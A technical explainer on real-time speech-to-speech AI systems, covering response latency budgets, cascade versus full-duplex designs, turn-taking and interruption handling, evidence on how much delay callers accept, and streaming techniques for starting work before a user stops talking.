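# Comparing real-time speech-to-speech AI systems: response latency, streaming audio and interruptions

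## How a spoken exchange with an AI system works

A speech-to-speech AI system listens to a person through a microphone and answers aloud. Examples include ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and the voice calls in ByteDance's Doubao app, and businesses use similar systems to answer the telephone. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice or dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The models mostly run in data centres. Outside developers reach them through a real-time service, a provider's hosted interface that accepts and returns live audio.

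How such a system feels to use depends largely on its response latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the system's answer. People in conversation typically leave about 200 milliseconds (ms) between turns, so a wait of a second or two is noticeable. A system that answers too early talks over a user who has only paused to think.

### From microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a traveller at a laptop asks, "When does the last train to Leeds leave?" The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and software cuts the stream into short pieces called frames. The test calls in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) used 20 ms frames, each holding 160 numbers at telephone quality. At that length, a two-second question fills 100 frames. The laptop compresses each frame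 and sends it while the traveller is still talking. This is called streaming input, and it lets later stages start before the question ends.

*Voice AI & Voice Agents* (2025), from the maintainers of Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents, gives typical times for the steps between a Mac's microphone and its loudspeaker. Capturing the sound takes 40 ms, compressing it 21 ms and sending it across the network about 10 ms. The audio then waits 40 ms in a jitter buffer, which briefly stores packets to even out their irregular arrival. Handling and decoding add a few milliseconds, so 114 ms pass before any component analyses the sound.

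The analysis starts with a voice activity detector (VAD), which decides whether a short piece of audio contains speech. The most basic VADs measure loudness, while others, such as the widely used Silero, are small trained models. A VAD can detect that the traveller has gone quiet, but not whether the question is complete. Deciding that the user has finished and is not merely pausing is called end-of-turn detection. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Many systems add a trained detector that also uses how the sentence sounded. The Pipecat maintainers allow 300 ms for this stage and for transcribing the speech.

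A language model then composes the answer, producing its first words in about 350 ms. Software collects them into a sentence (20 ms), and a speech synthesiser takes another 120 ms to produce the first audio. The system can prepare the rest of the answer while the opening plays, so only the first piece of each stage's output adds to the wait. The audio takes 89 ms to pass through compression, the network, a buffer and the loudspeaker. The total wait is 993 ms.

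About 200 ms of that total falls outside the models and the detectors. Most of it is transport delay, the time audio spends travelling and being buffered between the listener and the part of the service that processes it. A question about trains may also need a tool call, in which the language model gets data, here a timetable, from another program. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three systems, measuring the wait from the end of the caller's speech to when the caller would hear the answer. The median wait was 0.9 to 1.1 seconds longer for responses with a tool call than for those without one. They describe this as an approximate measure of the delay a tool call adds, since the questions that need a tool may differ in other ways too.

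The Pipecat maintainers could add up their list because it counts transcription and end-of-turn detection as one item. The recogniser transcribes while the detector waits to see whether the speaker will go on, and the language model needs both results before it can start. If the recogniser takes *R* and the detector takes *E*, both counted from the end of speech, the model can start after the larger of the two. If *R* is 230 ms and *E* is 600 ms, the wait is 600 ms, and a recogniser twice as fast would not shorten it. The Pipecat system that Popoca Moran and colleagues examined behaved much like this. Its recogniser delivered the final transcript a median of 231 ms after the end of speech and finished before the detector in 99.3% of responses.

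Other stages overlap as well. LiveKit Agents, another open-source framework, starts the language model by default before the detector has confirmed the end of the turn, and in the same tests a median of 189 ms of the model's work ran during that wait. Even when stages run one after another, their medians may not add up to the median total. The wait for GPT-Live, OpenAI's 2026 voice model, was divided into four consecutive segments that add up exactly in every response. The four medians add up to 2,350 ms, but the median wait from the end of speech until the reply reached the listener's ear was 2,448 ms, because the middle value of each segment comes from a different response.

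### Cascades, native speech models and full-duplex operation

The chain just described is a cascade: a voice system that links separate speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis stages. A large practical advantage is that its builders can choose, time and replace each part. But they also need a separate detector for the end of the turn, and the text passed between the stages carries only the words. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes this as a weakness of the company's own first voice product. The language model could not observe tone of voice, background noise or several speakers, and it could not laugh.

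A native speech model takes audio in and produces audio out in a single model, without a separate recogniser or synthesiser. It may still have to wait for the user to stop speaking, as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode did. That system's turn detection relied on silence, so, as OpenAI later acknowledged, a brief pause or some background noise could wrongly register as the end of a turn. Systems like this are half-duplex, meaning that they cannot listen and speak at the same time.

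A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. The term comes from telecommunications, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, notes; a telephone line is full-duplex, while a walkie-talkie is not. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), from the French laboratory Kyutai, describes a model that represents the conversation as two parallel streams of audio, one for the user and one for the system, and advances both in steps of 80 ms. At every step, the model takes in the latest piece of the user's stream and produces the next piece of its own, which may be speech or near-silence, and no step marks a change of turn. Other designs alternate rapidly between listening and producing output. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes a model that alternately listens for 200 ms and outputs for 200 ms, with the output being silence for most of the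 time that the user is talking.

Being native and being full-duplex are independent properties of a system. Advanced Voice Mode, for example, was native but half-duplex. Défossez and colleagues mention an earlier attempt at full-duplex conversation that used a cascade, in which a recogniser ran in parallel with a text generator that fed a streaming synthesiser.

| Stage | Cascade | Half-duplex native speech model | Full-duplex native speech model |
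|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, network, playback | Present | Present | Present |
| Speech detection | Separate VAD | Usually a separate VAD | Inside the model |
| End of turn | Silence rule or separate detector | Usually a silence rule | Follows from the model's continuous output of speech or silence |
| Recognition | Separate model, produces text | Inside the model | Inside the model |
| Composing the answer | Language model | Same model | Same model, often with a second one for harder work |
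| Producing the voice | Separate synthesiser | Same model | Same model |

The second model in the last column is a text model that handles searches and difficult reasoning for GPT-Live, which can keep talking while it waits for the result. Developers choose the text model, so two products built on GPT-Live may behave quite differently. Although GPT-Live is full-duplex, it also supports turn detection for developers who want to keep building around conventional turn boundaries, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

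### From turn-based assistants to full-duplex services

Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant waited for a wake word, transcribed one request, converted it into a structured query and read out a result. This design suited short commands. Large language models made open-ended conversation possible, and the first ChatGPT Voice Mode put such a model between a speech recogniser and a speech synthesiser. It was slow, with average latencies of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI.

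Those figures appeared in OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and audio together. OpenAI said that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 ms and in 320 ms on average. The company did not state where on the audio path it started or stopped timing for any of these figures, so readers cannot compare them directly with delays measured at a user's ear. GPT-4o's voice later reached ChatGPT as Advanced Voice Mode.

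Kyutai unveiled Moshi in July 2024, before OpenAI had released GPT-4o's voice feature to the public. The laboratory announced a theoretical latency of 160 ms and a practical latency of 200 to 240 ms (The Decoder, 2024). The paper published that October gave 200 ms. The theoretical figure equals two of the model's 80 ms steps, so it excludes network delay.

Full-duplex models reached mass-market products in 2026. In April ByteDance rolled out Seeduplex across its Doubao app, replacing a model that was already native but half-duplex. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) reported about 250 ms less delay at the end of a turn and 40% fewer premature responses than with the old model. The company was comparing its own products and did not say at which points it measured the delay. It also acknowledged that the model's overall fluency was still considerably short of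 human conversation. In July GPT-Live replaced the older voice models as the default in ChatGPT. In August ByteDance added SeedRealtime, which handles video as well as sound (Yicai Global, 2026). OpenAI opened GPT-Live to developers on 10 September, which let outsiders connect test programs to it.

### Pauses, backchannels and barge-ins

Listening while speaking matters because people do not take turns cleanly. For example, the traveller might telephone a railway's voice agent and say, "I need a train to Leeds on...", stop for almost a second, and add "Friday morning." The agent should wait through this mid-sentence pause. The agent then starts to list the trains, and after the first one the traveller murmurs "mm-hm". This is a backchannel, a short sound that shows attention without trying to take a turn, so the agent should carry on. While the agent is describing the second train, the traveller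 says, "Mm, no, make that Saturday." This is a barge-in, in which the traveller speaks over the system to take a turn, and the agent should stop and switch to Saturday.

Researchers define interruptions somewhat differently. *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relies mostly on timing. It defines a unit of speech as a stretch with more than 200 ms of silence on either side. A silence between two units from the same speaker is a pause, and a silence between units from different speakers is a gap. An interruption is overlapping speech in which both speakers are trying to take the turn, and it succeeds if the interrupter's unit outlasts the other one. *TurnBench* (Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of turn-taking from the voice company Sesame, defines an interruption by the listener's intention to take the floor. Intention is closer to what a voice agent has to respond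 to, but a program cannot detect it directly from a recording, and Eskimez and colleagues had three people annotate every conversation.

The pause is hard to handle because silence is a poor signal that a speaker has finished. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which silences within one speaker's turn tended to be longer than silences between speakers. A detector that waits long enough to allow for the caller's hesitation after "on" will therefore also be late after every complete sentence. A human listener can tell from the words that a sentence stopping at "on" is unfinished, but a detector that only times silence cannot.

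A backchannel and a barge-in are hard to tell apart when the sound starts. In the invented call, both begin with the same hum. After 200 ms, a detector has only ten frames of "mm", which don't distinguish agreement from objection. The sound might not even come from the caller, because a voice in the next room or the agent's own speech leaking back into the microphone can look much the same. Eskimez and colleagues found that systems reacting to the first frame of a listener's speech catch interruptions quickly but imprecisely, while systems that wait for more evidence are precise but slow. By default, Pipecat waits for 0.2 seconds of detected speech before it stops talking, and LiveKit waits for 0.5 seconds. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played short acknowledgements over the agents, Pipecat stopped at 26 of 28 and LiveKit at 21 of 22.

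### One delay, several possible causes

Someone testing such a system from outside hears only the total delay. Suppose two services each answer 1.2 seconds after the user stops. One spends 200 ms on transport, 300 ms on end-of-turn detection and 700 ms on its model. The other spends 100 ms, 800 ms and 300 ms. The second model is more than twice as fast, but a more cautious detector setting offsets the difference. Systems that work at similar speeds can also have different total delays. Popoca Moran and colleagues built the same negotiating agent on Pipecat and on LiveKit, with the same recogniser, language model and synthesiser, and timed both on the listener's side from the end of the caller's speech to the first substantive answer. The median wait was 2,616 ms for Pipecat and 3,090 ms for LiveKit. However, Pipecat was running on the same computer as the test program, while LiveKit's audio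 went through a cloud server, and transport took about 188 ms for Pipecat and 637 ms for LiveKit. Without transport, the medians were 25 ms apart. They could subtract transport because both frameworks record when they detect the end of speech and when they release their first audio. GPT-Live does not report when it detects the end of speech, and they could not establish from outside OpenAI's service where most of its wait arose.

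## Deciding how much delay users will accept

A caller hears only the total delay, so a tester has to decide how much is acceptable. Linguists have measured how quickly people answer each other, and experimenters have deliberately delayed replies from people and machines to see how listeners react. Their results narrow the choice to a range, within which the tester has to use judgement.

### How quickly people answer each other

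*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compares answers to yes–no questions in ten languages. The researchers used video and counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer. In every language, the most common gap between question and answer was between 0 and 200 ms. The averages varied more, and *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) gives them as 7 ms for Japanese, 236 ms for English and 468 ms for Danish.

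Linguists count an overlap as a negative gap, so early starts cancel out late ones in an average. The 7 ms average for Japanese speakers therefore does not mean that they react almost instantly. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 English telephone conversations and found overlaps in 30% of changes of speaker, with a median length of 205 ms.

Eskimez and colleagues warn that a system tuned to English timing might feel sluggish to a Japanese speaker and pushy to a Danish one. But the differences between languages may depend on the kind of conversation. Levinson and Torreira also cite a set of telephone calls in which people arranged travel, where the average gap was 380 ms in English, 363 ms in German and 389 ms in Japanese. The figures from the two sets of recordings are only roughly comparable because researchers coded them differently. Still, a call to arrange travel is much more like a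 customer-service call than a chat between friends is, so about 400 ms is probably a better human reference for a service line than 200 ms.

These gaps are too short for a listener to wait for silence before planning a reply. People need at least 600 ms to plan a single word. Even with an answer ready, a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise a silence, because some consonants contain silent stretches nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 ms. Levinson and Torreira therefore put the fastest realistic reaction to silence at about 550 ms, yet 70 to 82% of changes of speaker in the recordings they reviewed happened within 500 ms. They conclude that listeners usually predict how a turn will end and plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Brain recordings support this conclusion, showing signs of preparation about 1,200 ms before the end of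 a turn when that end was predictable.

### What a late answer suggests to the listener

Listeners seem to know that refusals tend to come late. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reports the timing of 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations and similar proposals in recorded telephone calls. Most acceptances and refusals came equally quickly, but refusals were more common after a gap of about 700 ms. An unqualified "yes" was less likely after a gap of more than 300 ms.

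Kendrick and Torreira also describe a 2006 experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan. Participants heard simulated telephone calls in which one friend asked another for a favour, such as a lift, and the other always agreed. The experimenters set the gap before the "Sure!" to 0, 600 or 1,200 ms, and participants rated the speaker as less willing as the gap grew. Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long*, obtained the same result with 28 German listeners and found that perceived willingness fell most clearly above 600 ms.

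Delay also affects how close two speakers seem. Dartmouth's *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022) describes an experiment in which listeners heard clips of real conversations with the response times shortened, lengthened or left alone. They judged the speakers to be more connected when responses came faster. The lengthened gaps were twice as long as the originals, according to *Hearing-loss related variations in turn-taking time affect how conversations are perceived*.

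All of these listeners were overhearing other people, whereas someone waiting for an answer can also respond to the silence. *Whose turn is it anyway*, a study of video calls with transmission delay, shows that speakers treated a long silence as a missing answer. In all but three cases they gave the other person a new chance to respond, for example by repeating the question or prompting for a yes or no. Doing the same with a voice agent could make a slow reply worse, because the caller may try again just as the agent starts to answer, and the agent may treat that as a barge-in.

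### What telephone delay limits cover

Telephone engineers' published limits on delay apply to transmission. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, recommends in *One-way transmission time* (2003) that planners keep one-way network delay below 400 ms. If the delay from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear stays below 150 ms, most applications will have "essentially transparent" interactivity, although even delays under 100 ms can affect some highly interactive tasks.

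To compare these figures with response latency, a tester has to count the delay in both directions. If the other person takes *g* to answer and the one-way delay is *d*, the caller hears a gap of *g* + 2*d*. A person who answers after 200 ms over a line with a 150 ms delay seems to take 500 ms. At 400 ms each way, the same answer seems to take a full second. So people put up with an extra 300 ms on every reply in ordinary telephone calls, apparently without much trouble. The recommendation doesn't cover how long a machine may take to compose its answer.

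### Where the four-second threshold comes from

Popoca Moran and colleagues judged the waits in their automated freight calls against a limit of 4 seconds. They say longer delays degrade the user's experience. They took the limit from *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025).

Maslych and colleagues had 54 participants at a university (average age 22) talk in virtual reality to nine animated characters working in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A cascade with a language model produced the replies. The character began its answer 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds after the participant pressed a button to finish speaking, which made the end of the turn unambiguous. During the wait, the character did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's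 see...". Each participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behaviour and rated each character on a five-point scale.

The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that one factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Rating | Effect of delay | Effect of filler type |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | 0.422 | 0.081 |
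| Good impression | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| Engagement | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| Willingness to interact again | 0.074 | 0.011 (not significant) |
| Competence | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Discomfort | 0.021 | 0.006 (not significant) |

Participants noticed the delay easily, but it had much less influence on what they thought of the character. They still tended to prefer faster characters overall. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with the 1.5-second delay as their favourite, compared with 18 expected by chance, and 33 chose one with the 6.5-second delay as their least favourite. The experimenters had not told them that response speeds differed.

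The evidence for a threshold at 4 seconds is weak. Maslych and colleagues tested only delays of 1.5, 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, and chose the middle one because earlier work had suggested it as the limit of comfortable silence. Without fillers, participants rated the characters as slower at each longer delay. Engagement was significantly lower at 6.5 seconds than at 4.0. On the remaining four ratings, the only significant difference was between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds. A steady decline with no threshold would produce much the same pattern. The study therefore supports saying that 6.5 seconds is clearly too long and that 1.5 seconds is better than 4.0, at least in how fast the agent seems, but it does not show that users are content with any delay under 4 seconds.

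### First sound and first content

A reply can begin with a sound that carries no content, so a tester needs to measure both the time to the first sound and the time to the first content. Kendrick and Torreira found the same problem in human calls. In one refusal of an invitation, the first audible part of the response came after 151 ms, but the first word of the actual reply came after 767 ms. In the freight calls, GPT-Live was 471 ms faster than the Pipecat agent to the first sound, but its lead in time to the first content was not distinguishable from zero.

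A filler makes a long wait seem shorter. In the virtual-reality experiment, spoken fillers with gestures improved the rating for speed at 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, even though participants were asked how quickly the agent began to respond "meaningfully". In direct comparisons with silence, these fillers did not significantly improve any of the other five ratings, and the loading icon improved none of the six. Still, 35 of 54 participants ranked the spoken and gestured filler first for future systems. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite two more studies in support of fillers. Shiwa and colleagues tested them with communication robots in 2009. Gonzales and colleagues tested them with virtual-reality agents in 2025 and found that they also made the agents seem more natural and humanlike.

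It is unclear how much of this applies to phone calls, because a caller cannot see a thinking gesture. When Maslych and colleagues asked which part of the filler had helped more, 16 participants chose the gestures, 14 chose the voice and 24 rated them equally.

The wording of a filler may also matter. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple fillers such as "uh" made a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while fuller ones such as "let me think" did not. Kendrick and Torreira point out that people often begin refusals with an audible breath or a word such as "well", so a caller who asks for a refund and hears "Hmm..." might reasonably expect a no. "I'll look up that order" avoids that suggestion and tells the caller that the agent has understood.

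Fillers such as "mm" can make a comparison misleading, because they can shorten a service's time to first sound without making its answer arrive any sooner. They can also delay the answer. If the answer is ready after 500 ms but the system is in the middle of a one-second filler, the caller has to wait for the filler to finish.

### Whether a machine should match human timing

Several findings support using human timing as the target for a machine. Listeners judged the same words differently once the gap passed about 600 ms. People in the virtual-reality study reacted to slow machines in the same direction, and 25 of the 54 gave quick responses as the main reason for choosing their favourite character. Callers probably repeat a question after a silence whether the listener is a person or a machine, since they need to know whether anyone heard.

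There are also good reasons to allow a machine more time. The telephone experiments measured how willing a friend seemed to do a favour. An agent reading out a delivery date is not deciding whether to be helpful, so a pause may suggest less about its attitude. People also keep gaps short by predicting when the other speaker will finish, and they accept the frequent small overlaps that result. A machine that aimed for the same average gap but predicted less accurately would cut off callers who had only paused.

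Users may even take a delay as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) had people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a language model's output to begin while they worked on creative and advice tasks. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the output as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. They attributed the delays to the AI deliberating, although long waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability. The study did not test voice systems, and a telephone caller has nothing to do during a 9-second silence. In the virtual-reality study, longer waits lowered competence ratings. Shortening a delay may not always make a better impression, but this result is no reason to slow a voice agent down.

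The evidence also doesn't cover machines that respond in under 1.5 seconds. The listening experiments with fixed gaps went up to 1,200 ms but used human speakers. The virtual-reality experiment used machines, but its software could not respond faster than 1.5 seconds. For shorter delays, a tester has to guess how far reactions to human speakers apply to machines.

### Choosing figures for a customer-service line

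Suppose a retailer wants a voice agent to answer calls from customers who want to track an order, change a delivery date or return something. The retailer decides to time every response at the caller's handset, starting when the caller stops speaking. It needs to set a target for the median delay, a limit for the slowest responses and the smallest difference between two services that would affect its choice.

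The proposed target is a median of 1.5 seconds to the first content, for answers that need no lookup. This is the shortest delay that Maslych and colleagues tested with a language-model agent, and the one most participants preferred. It is also feasible, since the Pipecat maintainers' example adds up to 993 ms over an ordinary internet connection, and a telephone network with a 150 ms delay each way would bring that to about 1.3 seconds. A target of 600 ms would follow the human evidence more closely, but it would leave the end-of-turn detector very little time to detect whether a caller reading an order number had finished. The 1.5-second target is still demanding, since the three freight agents had medians of 1.8 to 2.1 seconds without a tool call.

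**The proposed limits, which 95% of all answers should meet, are 2 seconds to the first sound and 3 seconds to the first content.** A 4-second limit for content would be hard to defend because the experiment shows little about delays that long, and because slow answers affect more calls than the remaining 5% suggests. If a call contains ten answers and slow ones occur independently, the chance of at least one exceeding the limit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A 3-second limit also leaves room for lookups. A tool call added about a second in the freight study, so an answer that normally takes 1.5 seconds would take about 2.5.

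The shorter limit for the first sound is meant to keep callers from giving up on an answer. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for 2 seconds and answers "Probably not" himself. The agent can meet this limit with a short filler when a lookup is slow and skip it otherwise.

**The smallest difference between medians worth caring about is 300 ms.** Popoca Moran and colleagues used 200 ms, a criterion they set themselves, as no standard states when a difference becomes noticeable in a call. The ITU recommendation gives some support for a slightly larger figure because most applications are unaffected by one-way delays of up to 150 ms, and a 150 ms delay each way adds 300 ms to every reply. Roberts, Francis and Morgan found an effect on listeners, but the gaps they compared differed by 600 ms. A retailer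 could reasonably prefer 200 ms if its calls consist of many quick exchanges, since small delays then add up.

The retailer should fix this margin before seeing any results, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did, and then compare it with the confidence interval for the difference, the range of values that fit the data. Suppose service A is 250 ms faster than service B at the median, with a 95% interval from 150 to 350 ms. The interval excludes zero, so A is faster, but it includes the 300 ms margin, so it is unclear whether the advantage is large enough to matter. Testing more calls might settle this. If the interval ran from 50 to 200 ms, A would still be faster, but the retailer could ignore the difference and choose on price or accuracy. An interval from 400 to 700 ms would be a good reason to prefer A, provided A did not gain its speed by cutting callers off.

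## How systems start work before the user stops talking

A 1.5-second target is hard to meet if every stage starts only after the caller stops talking. A system can instead process sound as it arrives, transcribe it, draft an answer and look things up while the caller is still talking, or while the end-of-turn detector waits to confirm that the caller has finished. Because the system is working from part of a question, it may have to discard or undo some of this work when the rest arrives.

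### Chunk length and the latency floor

Streaming models process sound in fixed-length chunks, one per step. If a caller stops talking partway through a chunk, the model doesn't receive that chunk until it is full. If callers are equally likely to stop at any point in a chunk of length *C*, this wait averages *C*/2 and can approach *C*. The model then needs time *p* to compute its output. If it has to finish computing before it plays anything, the first sound comes on average at least *C*/2 + *p* after the caller stops.

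With long chunks, the wait varies a lot from one question to the next. If a model uses 1,040 ms chunks and the first starts when the caller starts to speak, a 4.0-second question ends 880 ms into the fourth chunk, and the model has all of it 160 ms later. A 4.2-second question ends 40 ms into the fifth chunk, so the model waits a full second. A tester who always plays the same recording could get either result by chance, so it is worth varying the length of silence before the question.

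*D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of chunk length by converting Alibaba's half-duplex model Qwen3-Omni to full-duplex operation at five chunk lengths. Each version was tested on Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded user speech to a model and scores when it responds. Latency is measured from the end of the user's turn to the start of the model's speech and excludes network delay. In the table, the time to fill the chunk is calculated as *C*/2, and the computing times come from a separate test on one graphics processor (GPU).

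| Chunk length | Average time to fill the chunk | Time to compute a chunk | Measured response latency | Pauses in which the model stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 40 ms | 57 ms | 521 ms | 21.3% |
| 160 ms | 80 ms | 110 ms | 539 ms | 19.0% |
| 320 ms | 160 ms | 216 ms | 710 ms | 25.5% |
| 640 ms | 320 ms | 429 ms | 1,010 ms | 55.1% |
| 1,040 ms | 520 ms | 682 ms | 1,380 ms | 61.6% |

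With 1,040 ms chunks, filling and computing a chunk could account for up to 1.2 seconds of the 1.38-second wait. With 80 ms chunks, they account for about 0.1 of the 0.52 seconds, and halving the chunk from 160 to 80 ms saved only 18 ms. Most of the remaining wait is probably a delay the model learned from its training conversations, in which Chang and colleagues placed the signal to respond 640 ms after the user's last audible sound, whatever the chunk length. Shortening the chunks further would hardly help, so a faster version would need to recognise the end of a turn sooner.

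The shortest chunks also came with more false starts. The 80 ms version stayed silent through about a fifth of mid-sentence pauses, compared with three-fifths for the 1,040 ms version. Chang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between responsiveness and tolerance of pauses. However, shorter chunks do not always lead to more false starts. LLaMA-Omni 2, a second model they converted, stayed silent through 74.5% of pauses with 100 ms chunks and 70.8% with 800 ms chunks. Answer quality depended only slightly on chunk length. On VoiceBench, a set of spoken tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the Qwen versions scored 70.1 out of 100 at 80 ms and 73.0 at 1,040 ms. The original half-duplex model scored 86.8, so the conversion lowered the score far more than shortening the chunks did.

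Computing speed limits how short a chunk can be. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex system that processes audio in 80 ms steps. Each step must finish within 80 ms, or audio queues up and the delay keeps growing. If each step took 90 ms, the system would fall 125 ms further behind with every second of audio. The Qwen version took 57 ms per step, but that was on a dedicated GPU with no conversation history. The steps must also continue through silences, so the provider pays for computing throughout the call.

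In some models, the encoder, which converts sound into a form the language model can use, adds more delay. Encoders built for finished recordings use later sound to interpret earlier sound. BayLing-Duplex, for example, uses 800 ms chunks, but its encoder takes blocks of up to 4 seconds, and Chang and colleagues measured its latency at 5.57 seconds. For their own models, they trained a streaming copy of the original encoder to reproduce the original's output without access to later chunks.

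Chunk length also affects latency in cascades. *HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a turn-taking detector for cascades that makes a decision every 240 ms. The mean latency on Full-Duplex-Bench was 160 ms for the detector's model and 625 ms for the whole cascade. A 240 ms chunk adds 120 ms on average, about a fifth of the cascade's total.

Chunk boundaries also split words, so the detector might receive only "sat" from "Saturday". The developers therefore trained HiThink Turn on recordings cut off at chunk boundaries. Without these recordings in training, the cascade's mean latency fell slightly, to 605 ms, but it responded to only 84.2% of finished turns, down from 95.8%. The developers traced the lower latency mainly to premature decisions on split words.

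### Feeding the user's audio to a model that is speaking

Half-duplex models can also stream their input, processing a question as it arrives and speaking once it has ended. Full-duplex models must take in the user's audio while producing their own. This is harder because a language model normally extends a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words or codes for short stretches of sound, and designers have to fit a second stream into that process.

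The D2 models interleave the streams. For each chunk, the model adds the user's latest audio to the sequence, then its own audio from the previous chunk, and then generates its next output. Feeding back its own audio gives the model a record of its recent speech. Interleaving uses three positions in the sequence for every 80 ms, or 22,500 in a ten-minute call, and many of them hold only silence.

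Channel fusion is more compact. In the system from *An LLM Is All You Need*, each step combines the user's latest 80 ms of audio with the model's previous token into a single input, so a ten-minute call takes 7,500 positions. Each step outputs a piece of a word or a timing token, such as one that starts or ends the system's turn. While the system is silent, rules limit the output to staying silent or starting to speak. The model therefore decides 12.5 times a second whether the user has finished, without a separate detector.

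A third method, cross-attention, keeps the user's audio in a separate memory. The model reads from this memory as it generates each token, while its output stays in its own sequence.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, compared channel fusion with cross-attention by building both on the same small language model and training them the same way. The fused model understood questions better, scoring 50.7 against the cross-attention model's 38.3 for spoken answers on one set of factual questions. It also responded to 72% of interruptions, compared with 32% for the cross-attention model. But when the fused model failed to stop for an interruption, its speech often became incoherent, apparently mixing the user's words into its own answer, while the cross-attention model usually continued its original answer coherently.

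Lu and colleagues based the finding about coherence on examples and did not report how often the pattern occurred. They also tested only one model size, and larger models may behave differently. Their comparison still suggests that testers could usefully examine what a system says after it misses a barge-in, as well as how often it misses one.

### Transcribing during the end-of-turn wait

The easiest way to save time in a cascade is to run the recogniser while the detector waits for silence. If the recogniser starts only when the turn is over, its delay adds to the detector's.

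In *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system that transcribes the user as the audio arrives, but they also tried a separate recogniser that works on the finished turn. The separate recogniser added a median of 0.30 seconds per turn, but it was more accurate and raised the system's average score for choosing and filling in tool calls from 73.0% to 74.6%. On the hardest category, which required several calls to different tools at once, the score rose from 55.1% to 61.1%. Hu and colleagues used the slower recogniser in their later experiments. For a retailer whose callers read out order numbers, fewer errors may also be worth a 0.3-second delay.

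Recognising speech early saves little time if a later stage is the slowest. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system that recognises speech while the user is talking. After 100 ms of silence, it checks whether its language model expects the user's turn to end there, and only then starts to compose a reply. On Full-Duplex-Bench, two versions of its model still took about 1.2 seconds to take over after a finished turn. In the deployed system, the reply began an average of 2.7 seconds after the user stopped speaking, based on a single measurement at each of five question lengths. The developers identified speech generation as the main bottleneck.

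### Drafting an answer before the turn is confirmed

The language model can also start before the detector confirms that the user's turn has ended. Suppose the detector confirms this *E* after the user stops talking, and the model and synthesiser need *G* to produce the first sound. If they start when the turn is confirmed, the wait is *E* + *G*. If they start earlier, at time *e*, the wait is the larger of *E* and *e* + *G*. With *E* at 600 ms, *G* at 500 ms and *e* at 300 ms, the wait falls from 1,100 to 800 ms.

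Like LiveKit's framework, Deepgram's voice agent service prepares replies early. According to Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed*, the agent starts building a reply before its recogniser confirms that the user has finished, and holds back the audio until then. If the user continues, the system can drop the draft without the user hearing any of it.

Drafting a reply before the user has finished can waste computing. If a caller reads out an order number in three groups and pauses for 400 ms after each of the first two, a system that starts drafting after 300 ms of silence produces three drafts and uses only the last. Starting after 100 ms would save more time on simple questions but would also trigger drafts at many more hesitations.

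A system also has to keep unheard replies out of the conversation history. Otherwise, its language model might later refer to a delivery date that it drafted but the caller never heard. The same problem arises when a caller interrupts a long answer, because the system usually generates speech faster than it plays it. TASTE2 adds each part of a reply to the history only after sending the corresponding audio to the user's device, and deletes the rest when the user interrupts.

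### Calling tools while the user is still speaking

Lookups can start even earlier, before the user finishes the sentence. If a lookup takes time *L* and starts *d* earlier than it otherwise would, the time saved is at most the smaller of *L* and *d*. For example, starting a one-second lookup half a second earlier saves at most half a second.

The system has to judge when it has received enough to act on. HiThink Turn does this for barge-ins. Its detector was trained to react at the shortest opening of each sentence that, according to a language model, already showed the user wanted a response. Compared with waiting for the complete request, this raised the share of interruptions handled successfully in a test from 89% to 98%, and cut the mean time to a decision, among successes, from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. Knowing that a caller wants something is enough for the system to stop talking, but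 usually not enough for it to fill in a tool call. For example, "Can you move my delivery to..." shows that there is a request but not which day to look up.

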